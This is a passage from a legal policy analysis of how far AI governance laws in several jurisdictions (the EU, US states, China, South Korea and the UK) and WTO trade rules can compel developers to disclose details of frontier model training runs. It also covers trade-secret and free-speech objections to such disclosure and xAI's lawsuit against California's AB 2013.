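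Both laws are also unclear about what happens when one company retrains another's model. They count the original run together with any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could make a small firm a frontier developer if it did even a little fine-tuning on a freely available model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Legislators may have meant only the developer's own earlier models. The EU's one-third rule for modified models avoids this problem.

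### New York: a statement before development

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York therefore doesn't require developers to publish anything more about training runs than California does.

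New York's filing rules differ more from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers send their quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office must agree to any other schedule, whereas in California developers can set their own. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

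The more important difference is that New York requires a filing before development, which neither of the other two state provisions discussed here is known to do. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners, and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in it undergoes a "material change".

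As it stands, this is a register of companies, so a developer that files in December 2026 could train several models over the next two years without telling DIGIT about any of them. However, section 1428 also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear whether DIGIT could use those words to ask about training runs.

There is a good textual argument that it could, because "all the information" is broad and the list that follows is not presented as complete. Section 1429 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* strengthens the case by authorising the office to adopt rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the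 department's authority to make and enforce rules "broad" and points to the department's long record of regulating cybersecurity.

A developer would reply that every item on the list in section 1428 concerns the company, and that courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific items beside it. On that reading, DIGIT could ask for a tax number or a list of subsidiaries, but not for the data or dates of a training run. The developer could add that section 1429 lets the office "consider" new reporting requirements but does not expressly let it impose them. This point seems weak, because lawmakers would have had little reason to mention such requirements in a section on rulemaking if the office could never adopt them. A formal rule that relied on both sections would probably be safer for DIGIT than an extra box on the registration form.

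Such a rule could turn a two-yearly registration into advance notice of each large training run, without new legislation. Suppose DIGIT required each statement to list every planned run above 10²⁶ operations, with its expected compute and start date. A new run would then be a material change, so the company would have to renew its statement. Because the company may not develop a frontier model without a current statement, it would arguably have to renew it before it began training.

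DIGIT does not seem to have made a rule about disclosing the compute, data, dates or location of a training run. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Infobae's and National Law Review's accounts of the portal and the official guidance cover registration, deadlines and the filings already in the statute, but mention no such rule. This could change, because the office is still recruiting. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the office had just appointed its first full-time employee and that Hochul was looking for ways to build on the law.

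Even a new rule would not cover every run. The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a company trained a model in Texas with staff in California and kept it out of New York, it would have nothing to file there. Registration also depends on revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could do the 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP run and remain outside section 1428, although it would still have to publish a basic transparency report at release and report incidents.

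The penalty for not registering is small. DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day, or $156,000 over the whole example run. If a large developer fails to transmit a required document, which probably includes the disclosure statement, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how. Attorney General Letitia James has set up a unit to enforce the law and, according to Crowell & Moring, her office has encouraged AI workers to come forward as whistleblowers.

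If disclosure statements began to include training dates and sites, confidentiality would also need attention. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use risk reports, but not disclosure statements, from the state's freedom of information law, so companies would have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar information. DIGIT must also publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements.

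In New York, DIGIT may also send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That wording does not obviously exclude foreign governments, though legislators were probably thinking of American ones. DIGIT could not share the facts of a training run with any government, because it does not collect them. California's equivalent power covers incident reports and reports from employees, and names the possible recipients: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

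### Illinois: an auditor inside the company

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, preserved by CalMatters, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

An audit could show an outsider much more about a training run than any of the published reports do. To check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, an auditor might need to know when training began, when the company tested the model and what it did with the results. For example, a company that promised to test at every fourfold increase in compute could hardly prove that it had done so without showing its compute records. But the auditor could confirm compliance without giving those records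 to the state.

Crowell & Moring regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. That is fair, since a large developer would find it awkward to run a different safety programme for each state. But the laws do not require developers to report training runs, which the 2024 federal proposal would have required.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

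When Chinese authorities inspect a generative AI service, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. Article 19 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, imposes these duties and requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

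Article 19 does not mention compute, but if a provider disclosed its token count and its model's number of active parameters, an inspector might be able to estimate the pre-training compute by multiplying the two figures together and then by six. The inspector would still not know about later reinforcement learning unless the provider's explanation of its algorithms included it.

The Chinese measures have no compute threshold, so they cover small models as well as frontier ones. They regulate services to the public in China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public, so a company could complete a large training run before Article 19 applied. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials therefore learn about many models around the time of launch, but not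 at the start of training.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, alongside other conditions. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand materials and investigate if it suspects a breach.

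The longer version of the example run would pass Korea's compute threshold late in its reinforcement learning, as it would California's. The company's submission would then imply that its compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than either American state learns from a specific filing. But the Korean law covers the results of safety work and does not require a forecast of the next run. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

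The United Kingdom relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Since 2024, its AI Security Institute has tested several frontier models before release under agreements with the developers. These agreements can give its staff better access to a model than most regulators have. The institute can ask when a training run will finish, for example to schedule its tests, but the company can decline to answer. The lack of a legal duty would matter most when a company had something to hide or was in a hurry. In 2024 the government announced that it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

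### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

The Seoul commitments come closer to covering the training run itself than most of these laws, because signatories promise to assess risks during training. Under them, OpenAI would share sensitive details with the United States, and the Chinese signatory Zhipu would share them with China. Even if every company fully kept its promise, each government would learn mainly about its own companies, and the commitments do not ask governments to share what they learn with each other.

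In 2023 the G7, through its Hiroshima Process, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and report on their models. The OECD publishes the answers, so foreign governments can read the same account as everyone else. However, the questions concern a company's general practices, so a company could answer them all truthfully during its largest training run without mentioning that run.

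### How the jurisdictions compare

The table compares these rules and the EU's with the eight items that Belfield wants companies to share. "Notice" means a duty to notify, and "on request" means an information request. "None" means no rule expressly covers the item. The EU's "filed" entries apply to companies that have signed its Code of Practice. The Illinois entries are based on The Paypers' description of the state's law as similar to California's.

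| Jurisdiction | Dates | Compute | Data | Capability | Monitoring in training | Site and power | Security | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | On request (duration) | Notice | Public summary; details on request | Filed by release | General plan filed | On request (energy) | General plan filed | On request |
| US federal, 2024 proposal (never adopted) | Notice (next six months) | Notice (above 10²⁶) | On request | On request | On request | Notice of large clusters | On request | On request |
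| US federal, now | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| California | None | None | Public at release (AB 2013) | Risk results public at release | None | None | General plan public | Public at release |
| New York, Illinois | None | None | None | Risk results public at release | None | None | General plan public | Public at release |
| China | None | None | On request | Security assessment for some services | None | None | None | None |
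| South Korea | None | Implied by filing | None | Risk results filed | General plan filed | None | None | None |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |

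## Can a developer lawfully refuse?

A developer can sometimes lawfully refuse, but its chances depend largely on who would see the information. An American company has serious constitutional arguments against publishing a list of its training data, but much weaker ones against giving the same list to a regulator in confidence. In the EU, the courts limit what officials may ask for, but a company cannot withhold information simply because it is commercially valuable.

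### Trade secrets in American law

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets.

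Monsanto made pesticides and had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before it could sell them. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978 the statute openly allowed some disclosure, and the Court held that Monsanto had accepted those terms by continuing to submit data in order to sell pesticides. The Court also refused to block the statute, because Monsanto could sue for compensation. A developer with a good claim might therefore receive compensation but still have to disclose.

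*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went better for the companies. Massachusetts required tobacco firms to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck down the scheme, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. The lead opinion applied the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. It concluded that publication would destroy the value of the recipes, and that Massachusetts could not demand them in exchange for permission to sell a lawful product, because such permission was not a special benefit like a pesticide registration.

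So it matters whether an AI model is more like a pesticide or a cigarette. No American law requires a licence to train or sell a model, which helps the developer. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court also declined to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, noting that raisins are a healthy snack and not a dangerous pesticide. But a government that wanted facts about a training run to find dangerous models could argue that, as in *Monsanto*, it was asking for safety information about a hazardous product. That argument would be harder to make for a list of datasets published mainly to help copyright holders.

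| Detail of the run | Is it a trade secret? | Claim against publication | Claim against confidential filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | Possibly before release; less so once outsiders can estimate it from the chips and training time | Modest: under *Monsanto*, clear advance notice helps the government, and one total reveals far less than the recipes in *Reilly* | Very weak |
| Full list of datasets and their sizes | Often, especially an unusual mixture of sources | Strong: close to the ingredient lists in *Reilly*, unless a court treats access to the market as a benefit, as in *Monsanto* | Weak, unless officials break a promise of secrecy |
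| Cluster location | Rarely, if permits or satellite images show the site | Weak under both cases; better for the dates when a particular run will occupy it | Very weak |

A developer would find it hard to challenge a confidential filing requirement as a taking, because a dataset list that only a few officials have read is still secret and rivals cannot use it. The developer's main worry is that the officials will publish it later.

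The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered that worry in a case about drug prices. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) writes that by May 2020 companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, and that Oregon had never published any information claimed as a trade secret. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that any use of the public-interest exception would be an unconstitutional taking. All three judges rejected this. Judge Bea, who dissented on another issue, reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained such an exception, so companies could not have expected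 absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court over the ruling.

A legislature that wants to publish facts about training runs would therefore be wise to say so before companies begin them. A law that applied to earlier runs would give developers a better claim.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have used it to challenge many disclosure laws. Under "strict scrutiny", the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Commercial speech gets less protection, and courts usually apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

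The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under this test, the government can compel a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a government interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

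In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited this leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

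A compute figure fits *Zauderer* better than that notice did, because it is a number about the company's own activity. The number is still a fact, not an opinion, even though an AI company might say that the dangers of large models are controversial. The company would have a much better argument against a duty to predict whether its next model will be dangerous.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) supports that argument. California had required social media companies to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their views on contested political questions. A developer could argue that asking which model capabilities it considers unacceptable is similar. The comparison is weaker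 for a test result, such as how often a model completed a hacking task.

A reporting requirement can face strict scrutiny even if the reports are confidential. As Koh notes, the Ninth Circuit applied that standard in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) to a confidential requirement covering companies' assessments of risks to children online. But she gives several reasons for treating ordinary reports to government more leniently than messages that a company must deliver to the public. Companies already file thousands of such reports, from tax returns to accident reports, and two other appeals courts have declined to treat them as compelled speech merely because they are compulsory. On this approach, strict scrutiny would apply if the report forced a company to express a political or ideological message. The outcome of the Oregon case did not depend on this question, because the court classed the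 drug reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

In his partial dissent, Judge Bea would have struck down the duty to explain a price increase but accepted the duties to report the price, time on the market and sales revenue on the same form. If a court treated a training report the same way, a developer would still have to report compute and dates even if it could refuse to forecast capabilities.

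The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish predictions about climate risk to their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the climate risk requirement would have applied to companies with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold SB 53 uses for large AI developers.

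By analogy, the example company could probably be required to report its own 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it rented the chips, because rented computing is much like purchased electricity. It would have a stronger objection to estimating how its customers might misuse the model.

A developer required to report before training could also argue that facts about a planned model are not commercial speech at all. In the Oregon case, the court stressed that the drugs were already on sale, whereas a planned model is not yet a product and may never become one. The climate ruling weakens this argument, because the court accepted that emissions figures matter to investors even when they do not describe a product. Compute probably matters to investors too, given what a large run costs. But one judge in the climate case dissented, reasoning that investors' interest does not turn company-wide emissions data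 into commercial speech.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main AI case on these questions concerns AB 2013, the Californian training-data law. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since January 2022. Mondaq lists the twelve categories that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which may be a range), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The summary must also give the dates when the developer first used the datasets in development, which might roughly indicate when training began, but only after the system is public. None of the categories covers compute or the location of the cluster.

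xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. It claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. A rival that learned the sources could buy or collect whatever it was missing, and the size would help it find gaps in its own training.

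xAI argued that the law took this property outright, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret and publication ends it. A court that accepted this would not need to weigh the *Penn Central* factors. As an alternative, the company argued that the law failed the *Penn Central* test too. On speech, it asked for strict scrutiny and said that the summaries would help competitors far more than consumers, who care how well a model performs. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague, since it does not define "dataset" or explain how much detail a high-level summary needs.

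The vagueness argument could weaken the trade-secret argument, because if a general summary is enough, a developer may be able to comply without revealing anything valuable. Mondaq reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries that refer only to broad categories of data, such as public information and data from partners. xAI had also posted a limited disclosure, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but it feared that California would find the disclosure insufficient.

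In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could bring the case, partly because California would not promise not to enforce the law against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But he found that xAI had not shown that its information was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To make a stronger claim, a developer will have to describe particular datasets to the judge, probably under seal, and explain what a rival would gain from each.

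The judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not whether AB 2013 is constitutional, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. As Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, the level of scrutiny is the main issue for other AI laws. The company wants strict scrutiny, the lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, and California wants something close to *Zauderer*. A broad win for the company could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The danger would be most immediate in California, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts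 in New York or Illinois.

Supporters of AB 2013 say the public has good reasons to know about training data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether a company has done so unless it discloses its data. This is a good reason to disclose the data to someone, but not necessarily to the public. A public list of dangerous biological datasets might help an attacker, and summaries as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's would not show whether a company had removed the data.

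The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the drug-price and climate decisions. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not published a decision by 28 November. If xAI loses the appeal, it can still pursue the case in the lower court with better evidence, while AB 2013 stays in force.

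### Limits on the European Commission's questions

A company in the EU cannot normally use trade secrets as a reason to refuse the Commission's questions. The law protects those secrets by requiring officials to keep the answers confidential, as in Article 78 of the AI Act. A company can, however, argue that the question itself is unlawful. The AI Act is too new to have its own case law on this, so the best guide is competition law, under which the Commission has long sent compulsory questionnaires to companies.

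In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a European Commission request for information from a cement company suspected of taking part in a cartel. The request was vast and came more than two years after the Commission's first inspections, but it described the suspected wrongdoing only vaguely. The Court held that a company must be able to tell what the investigation is about, so that it can judge whether the information is necessary and defend itself.

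A request to the example company for every record of every run since 2024, "to assess compliance with the AI Act", would be open to the same objection. The Commission would have a much stronger case if it asked only when the company committed its chips, and explained that it was checking the timing of the Article 52 notice. It might not need to suspect a breach first, because Article 91 allows requests to assess compliance, a broader purpose than investigating a suspected cartel. The stated purpose therefore matters more, since there may be no specific suspicion to limit the questions.

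*Orkem* (1989) gives companies limited protection against self-incrimination. The Court held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force a company to admit one. It struck out questions that asked a chemical company to explain the purpose of its dealings with competitors, because the answers could have amounted to a confession.

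If the same principle applies to the AI Act, which seems likely, the company would have to supply its chip reservations, training logs and compute calculations, but it could refuse to answer "Why did you notify us late?" It is less clear whether the company could refuse to say when it first knew the run would cross 10²⁵ FLOP, because under Article 52 that date may decide whether it broke the law. Officials could avoid the problem by asking for the planning documents and working out the date themselves.

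The Commission can also ask for internal messages in bulk. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld a demand for all documents that matched certain search terms. Meta had complained that phrases such as "big question" would bring in much irrelevant and private material, but the judges accepted the terms it had specifically challenged. Meta appealed the judgment, which also approved a virtual data room where a few officials could examine sensitive personal documents, with Meta's lawyers present, before adding any to the file.

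For a training run, the Commission could search for "10^25", "threshold" and the model's internal code name. The results would probably reveal more about what the company knew than any direct question. The judgment suggests that the sensitivity of documents is a better reason to control how officials read them than to withhold them.

A developer that thinks a request is unlawful can challenge it in the EU's courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend the request. Unless a judge suspends it, the developer may be fined for not answering. These rules protect a company best against vague demands for information about all its future plans, and worst against a precise question about the dates or compute of a run that the Act clearly covers.

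### The file as a target

Developers also have a security objection to disclosure, even to an honest regulator. A file containing the location, schedule, chip supplier and defences of every large training run would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than any single company's records, and the regulator's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's.

This has happened in chemical security. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held information about chemical plants, including their security plans. The agency said it found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it had to warn the plants that outsiders might have seen the information.

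The usual reply is that different people can have access to different details. For the example run, the public might learn only that the company was training a model above the legal threshold. The regulator's ordinary staff could see the compute and the approximate dates. A few cleared officials could visit the company's offices to view details of the exact location and security arrangements, but could not take copies. American law already allows part of this, since SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity and public safety.

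Tiered access answers most of the objection, but not all. Officials need to compare the compute, chips and training time to check a company's figures, so someone has to see all three together. Each government that receives the file is also another place it could be stolen from. The objection is strongest for details of a cluster's defences and a run's schedule, and weakest for the total compute of a finished run, which would tell a thief almost nothing about how to get in.

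## Do world trade rules on transparency reach training runs?

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, imposes some of the broadest duties on governments to inform each other. Each member must answer "all requests by any other Member for specific information" on certain matters that affect trade in services. If a training run were one of those matters, Canada could ask the United States for the example run's compute, dates and location, and the United States would have to reply.

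World trade rules on transparency do not cover a company's training run, because they apply to a government's own rules and international agreements. Trade law does require governments to disclose a great deal about how they regulate training. In a few unusual situations, it could also bring out facts about a single run.

### What WTO members must tell each other

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the WTO's *Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1995), applies to government measures "affecting trade in services". Selling online access to a model to customers abroad is most naturally a service. A company that trains a model for itself has not yet sold a service, but a law on training affects what the company can sell later, and WTO tribunals have read "affecting" broadly. The GATS therefore probably covers the EU's compute threshold and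 New York's registration rule.

Under Article III, each member must do four things:

1. Publish all relevant "measures of general application" promptly and, except in an emergency, no later than the day they take effect. It must also publish any international agreement it has signed that affects trade in services.
2. Tell the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, at least once a year, about new or changed laws, regulations and administrative guidelines that significantly affect the services on which it has made specific commitments.
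3. Promptly answer other members' requests for specific information about its measures of general application and its agreements.
4. Keep at least one enquiry point, an office that handles such questions.

A member may also report another member's measure to the Council, so a government that notices an unreported AI rule abroad can raise it there.

The duties to publish and to answer questions apply in every service sector. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that transparency is one of the few GATS obligations that cover all measures affecting trade in services, whatever promises a country has made to open its markets. The duty to report yearly to the Council is narrower because it depends on those promises. Regional and local rules count as a member's measures, so the United States must take reasonable steps to ensure that California and New York publish their AI laws.

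Article X of the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) sets a similar rule for goods. Governments must publish their trade laws, regulations, court decisions and administrative rulings of general application so that other governments and traders can learn about them. A rule on importing AI chips, for example, would have to be published.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) gives other countries earlier warning. It covers mandatory product rules and the procedures for testing whether products comply. According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024), a government must notify other members of a draft rule if it may significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standards or has none to follow. The notice must come early enough for them to comment. The government's enquiry point must also answer reasonable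 questions from interested parties abroad, including companies.

It is unclear how well the TBT Agreement fits AI. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the South Korean trade official 고 (Ko, 2026) points out that the agreement's drafters had in mind tangible goods with stable characteristics, whereas AI combines features of goods and services and keeps changing. A model that customers use over the internet is not obviously a "product".

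| | GATS Article III | GATT Article X | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade covered | Services | Goods | Goods |
| What a government publishes | Measures of general application | Laws and rulings of general application | Technical regulations and testing procedures |
| Notice of drafts | Not required | Not required | Required if the draft may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard |
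| Who can demand answers | Other members | Nobody, under Article X itself | Other members and interested parties in them |

### A licence for one training run

Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence, and licenses the example run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The licence might state the compute, dates, site and safety conditions. The GATS definition of "measure" includes individual decisions, so the licence is a measure. Other governments could demand to see it only if it were also "of general application".

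The leading case on those words is *EC–Poultry* (1998), in which Brazil complained about a European quota that let in 15,500 tonnes of frozen poultry a year duty-free, including 7,100 tonnes from Brazil. Each import under the quota needed a licence. Brazil argued that its traders could not tell whether a particular shipment would enter under the quota or outside it, and that Article X of the GATT entitled them to know.

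The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this. Europe had to publish its general licensing rules, and had done so, but a licence issued to a specific company or applied to a specific shipment was not a measure of general application. The Appellate Body accepted that officials always have to apply a general rule to particular cases, but that did not make the treatment of each case a general rule.

The decision interpreted the GATT, but the GATS uses the same phrase, and a later tribunal would probably read it the same way. On that reading, the country in the example must publish its licensing law but not the licence.

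A rule can be general even if it affects only a few companies. In *US–Underwear* (1997), a panel held that an American limit on imports from one country was of general application because it affected an unidentified number of businesses. If a country with only one frontier developer required "any developer" to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the law would be general because a second company could later become subject to it. A letter ordering the existing developer to report its next run would not be a general rule.

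The company has better rights to information about its licence than a foreign government does. If the country has made a GATS commitment on the licensed service, Article VI requires its officials to tell the applicant their decision within a reasonable time and, if asked, how the application is progressing. According to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*, some members have also agreed to add commitments to base authorisation on objective and transparent criteria. A foreign government could use those commitments to complain about vague criteria, but not to obtain the application.

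### When does a private act count as the state's?

The GATS covers measures by governments and by non-governmental bodies exercising powers delegated by a government. A company planning a training run exercises no such power. In *EC–Poultry*, whether a shipment came within the quota depended mainly on arrangements between private traders, and the Appellate Body held that governments had no duty to make importers keep exporters informed about those arrangements. By the same reasoning, the United States has no GATS duty to make a developer tell Canada whether its next run will pass a threshold.

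In *Japan–Film* (1998), a panel accepted that private conduct could count as a government's if the government was sufficiently involved. A ministry that ordered a company to train a model, and supervised the work, might meet that test. But a government bringing a complaint would still have to show that the conduct was a measure of general application, and an order to one company is not one.

The transparency rules would not reach much further if the state trained the model itself. The run would be the state's own conduct, but still not a rule that applied to others. If only government departments used the model, the service would probably fall outside the GATS, because the agreement excludes services that a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers. If the state sold access to the model, it would have to publish any general rules governing those sales.

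Delegation makes more difference. If a government gave an industry association the power to set binding compute limits and license training runs, the association's rules would count as the government's measures, and the government would have to take reasonable steps to ensure the association published them. The association's file on a particular company would remain an individual matter. Voluntary promises, such as those companies made in Seoul, are different because no government gave the companies power to regulate.

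Three less familiar provisions come closer to a company's operations:

- Article VIII concerns monopolies. If a member has reason to believe that another country's monopoly supplier is discriminating against foreigners or abusing its position, the Council for Trade in Services may ask that country for specific information about the relevant operations. The Council could ask a state-backed AI monopoly about its prices, and perhaps about the capacity of its cluster if the company blamed a shortage of chips. It would rarely have a reason to ask when the next run would begin.
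- Article IX concerns practices by other suppliers that may restrict competition. A government that receives a complaint must consult and share relevant public information. It must also offer other information it has, subject to its own law and a satisfactory confidentiality agreement. If two developers had agreed to keep chips from a rival, their computing capacity would be relevant.
- Article XV requires members to exchange information about subsidies to service suppliers, for use in negotiations on subsidy rules. Suppose a government revealed that it had paid $300 million, half the cost of a new cluster. Another government that knew each chip cost about $30,000 to buy and install could estimate that the cluster had 20,000 chips.

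None of these provisions gives early warning of a dangerous run, because a government would need a trade complaint or a negotiation before it could ask for information.

### Four questions from one government to another

Suppose Country B has a published law that requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, but its officials keep the licence register secret. Country A sends four questions to B's enquiry point.

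| Question | Does B have to answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What are your licensing rules? | Yes | They apply to any developer |
| What is your compute threshold? | Yes | It is part of those rules |
| How many licences have you granted? | Probably not | The number describes decisions in individual cases, though A has an argument |
| How much compute did the example company use? | No | The figure describes a company's activity, and B may also treat it as confidential |

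The first answer could be useful because A can ask for specific information about the rules as well as their text. For example, A could ask whether B counts reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate synthetic data. Knowing B's counting method would at least help A interpret any figure that a company later published. A could also ask for the application form, which would show what information B collects.

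B could avoid answering the second question if it had no general threshold, for example if its ministry wrote to each company separately and set a different limit in each letter. *EC–Poultry* suggests that B would not then have to disclose the limits. But if officials secretly applied the same limit to everyone, A could argue that this was a general measure that B should have published.

The third question is the hardest. A could argue that the number of licences is "specific information" about the licensing law, because nobody can understand a licensing system without knowing whether officials ever grant a licence. A WTO working paper on transparency offers some support, explaining that effective transparency typically requires information on how governments administer their rules, because how they apply a rule can matter as much as its content.

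B has the better argument, though. A separate agreement on import licensing for goods expressly requires governments to provide information about the licences they have granted. Brazil relied on it in *EC–Poultry* when it asked how Europe had distributed its licences, although the panel found that Brazil had not proved a breach. Article III of the GATS has no equivalent provision, which suggests that a general duty to explain one's rules does not automatically include licence statistics.

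B may well answer anyway, since a total is usually harmless. But if B had only one company able to train a frontier model, and B answered "one" in March and "two" in June, A would learn that this company had received permission for another large run, and roughly when.

The figure requested in the fourth question is a fact about a company. It would not become a rule even if it appeared in the application, the licence and several official reports. Nor would Article III oblige B to start collecting it.

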